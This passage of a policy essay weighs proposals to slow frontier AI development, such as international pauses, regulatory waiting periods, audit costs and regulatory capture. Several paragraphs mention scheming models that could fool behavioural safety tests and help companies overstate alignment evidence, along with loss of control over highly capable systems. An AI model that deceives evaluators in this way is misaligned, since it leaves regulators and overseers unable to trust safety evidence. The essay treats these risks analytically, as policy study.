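Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need China's agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed and China's leaders were determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

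Amodei and Lifland mainly disagree about how long it will take to learn to align superintelligent AI. Amodei hopes an extra year or two of research will be enough, while Lifland doubts that researchers are that close to knowing with high confidence how to do it, even with AI's help. A 12-month lead supported by export controls might barely cover one year of research, but no American company has ever had a lead long enough to cover five.

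Amodei's proposal would gain 2 to 5 months, well short of the year he says is needed. The rest would have to come from the agency extending the waiting period considerably, or from his plan to hold models back until they meet safety thresholds. Current tests also give only weak evidence about scheming, so it's hard to believe that a few months would settle the matter. But needing more time doesn't make China any more likely to accept a deal, and a unilateral pause that failed to bring one about would use up part of the American lead.

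The two positions overlap on what to do first. AI Futures Project has written that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation, even though its long-term plan starts with an international agreement. Representative Greg Casar wants to go further than either position. He responded to Amodei's essay by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

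### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that rules for laboratories with "armies of lawyers" let incumbents write the terms and shut everyone else out. Incumbents have asked for rules. OpenAI, for example, openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Center for Democracy & Technology also warns of "regulatory moats" in a paper cited in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

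The companies' drafts give some support to the charge of self-interest. Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's October draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law gave far more detail on how it would override state laws than on how anyone would measure danger or choose assessors.

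Bueno de Mesquita has a more charitable explanation for why companies ask for regulation, which is that a common constraint relieves each of them of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A company could easily have both motives, so it is more useful to look at which companies each rule burdens most. If an audit cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue, but only 0.03% at Anthropic, based on its third-quarter rate. A waiting period has little fixed cost and holds back whichever company has the strongest new model. Legislators can also exempt smaller companies. A June draft of federal legislation applied its binding requirements only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

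Le Pogam also complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The federal government has already used its power against Anthropic for other reasons, in a dispute over military use. Officials who could block any model might demand favours in return for approval.

Amodei had addressed part of this in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed limiting the blocking power to four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Lifland thinks contested judgments are unavoidable while the science of assessing risk is so poor, but prefers them to letting companies weigh the risks of their own products. The administration already blocks releases without published criteria, so a statute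 with a defined procedure could reduce officials' discretion. A fixed waiting period would leave them even less discretion, at least until the agency used its power to extend the period.

### Paying to restrict aligned models

The hardest complaint to answer is that if today's models are aligned, a mandate makes every developer and customer pay for restrictions that bring no benefit. Amodei himself believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, delaying an aligned model by even two months would mean many deaths that it could have prevented.

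Altman and Brockman of OpenAI argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what humans can understand. On this view, limiting an aligned model still offers some protection against that loss of control. But the argument applies to systems much more capable than people, and is a weaker reason to restrict a model that researchers can still understand.

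A more general reply is to make the rule temporary and relax it as evidence of alignment improves. OpenAI's limits would relax in this way, and for the first of them OpenAI suggests judging safeguards by how well people can monitor the model. A regulator could do the same with a waiting period, starting it at 90 days and cutting it to 30 once developers had better tests.

If the regulator cut the wait from 90 days to 30 only for the first company with convincing evidence that its models were aligned, that company would gain up to 60 days of access to each new model. Companies would then compete to show that their models were aligned, but they would also have a strong reason to exaggerate, and a scheming model would help them do it. If the regulator shortened the wait for everyone at once, each company could leave the expensive research to the others. As a compromise, the regulator could grant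 the shorter wait only to a company that published its method, so that rivals could soon qualify too.

The pieces of evidence would also have to be independent. Two independent results, each with a Bayes factor of 2 against scheming, would lower a 20% probability of scheming to just under 6%, the point at which the common rule in the opening example stops being worthwhile. Two clean results from the same sort of behavioural test would not be independent, because a model that could fool the first could probably fool the second.
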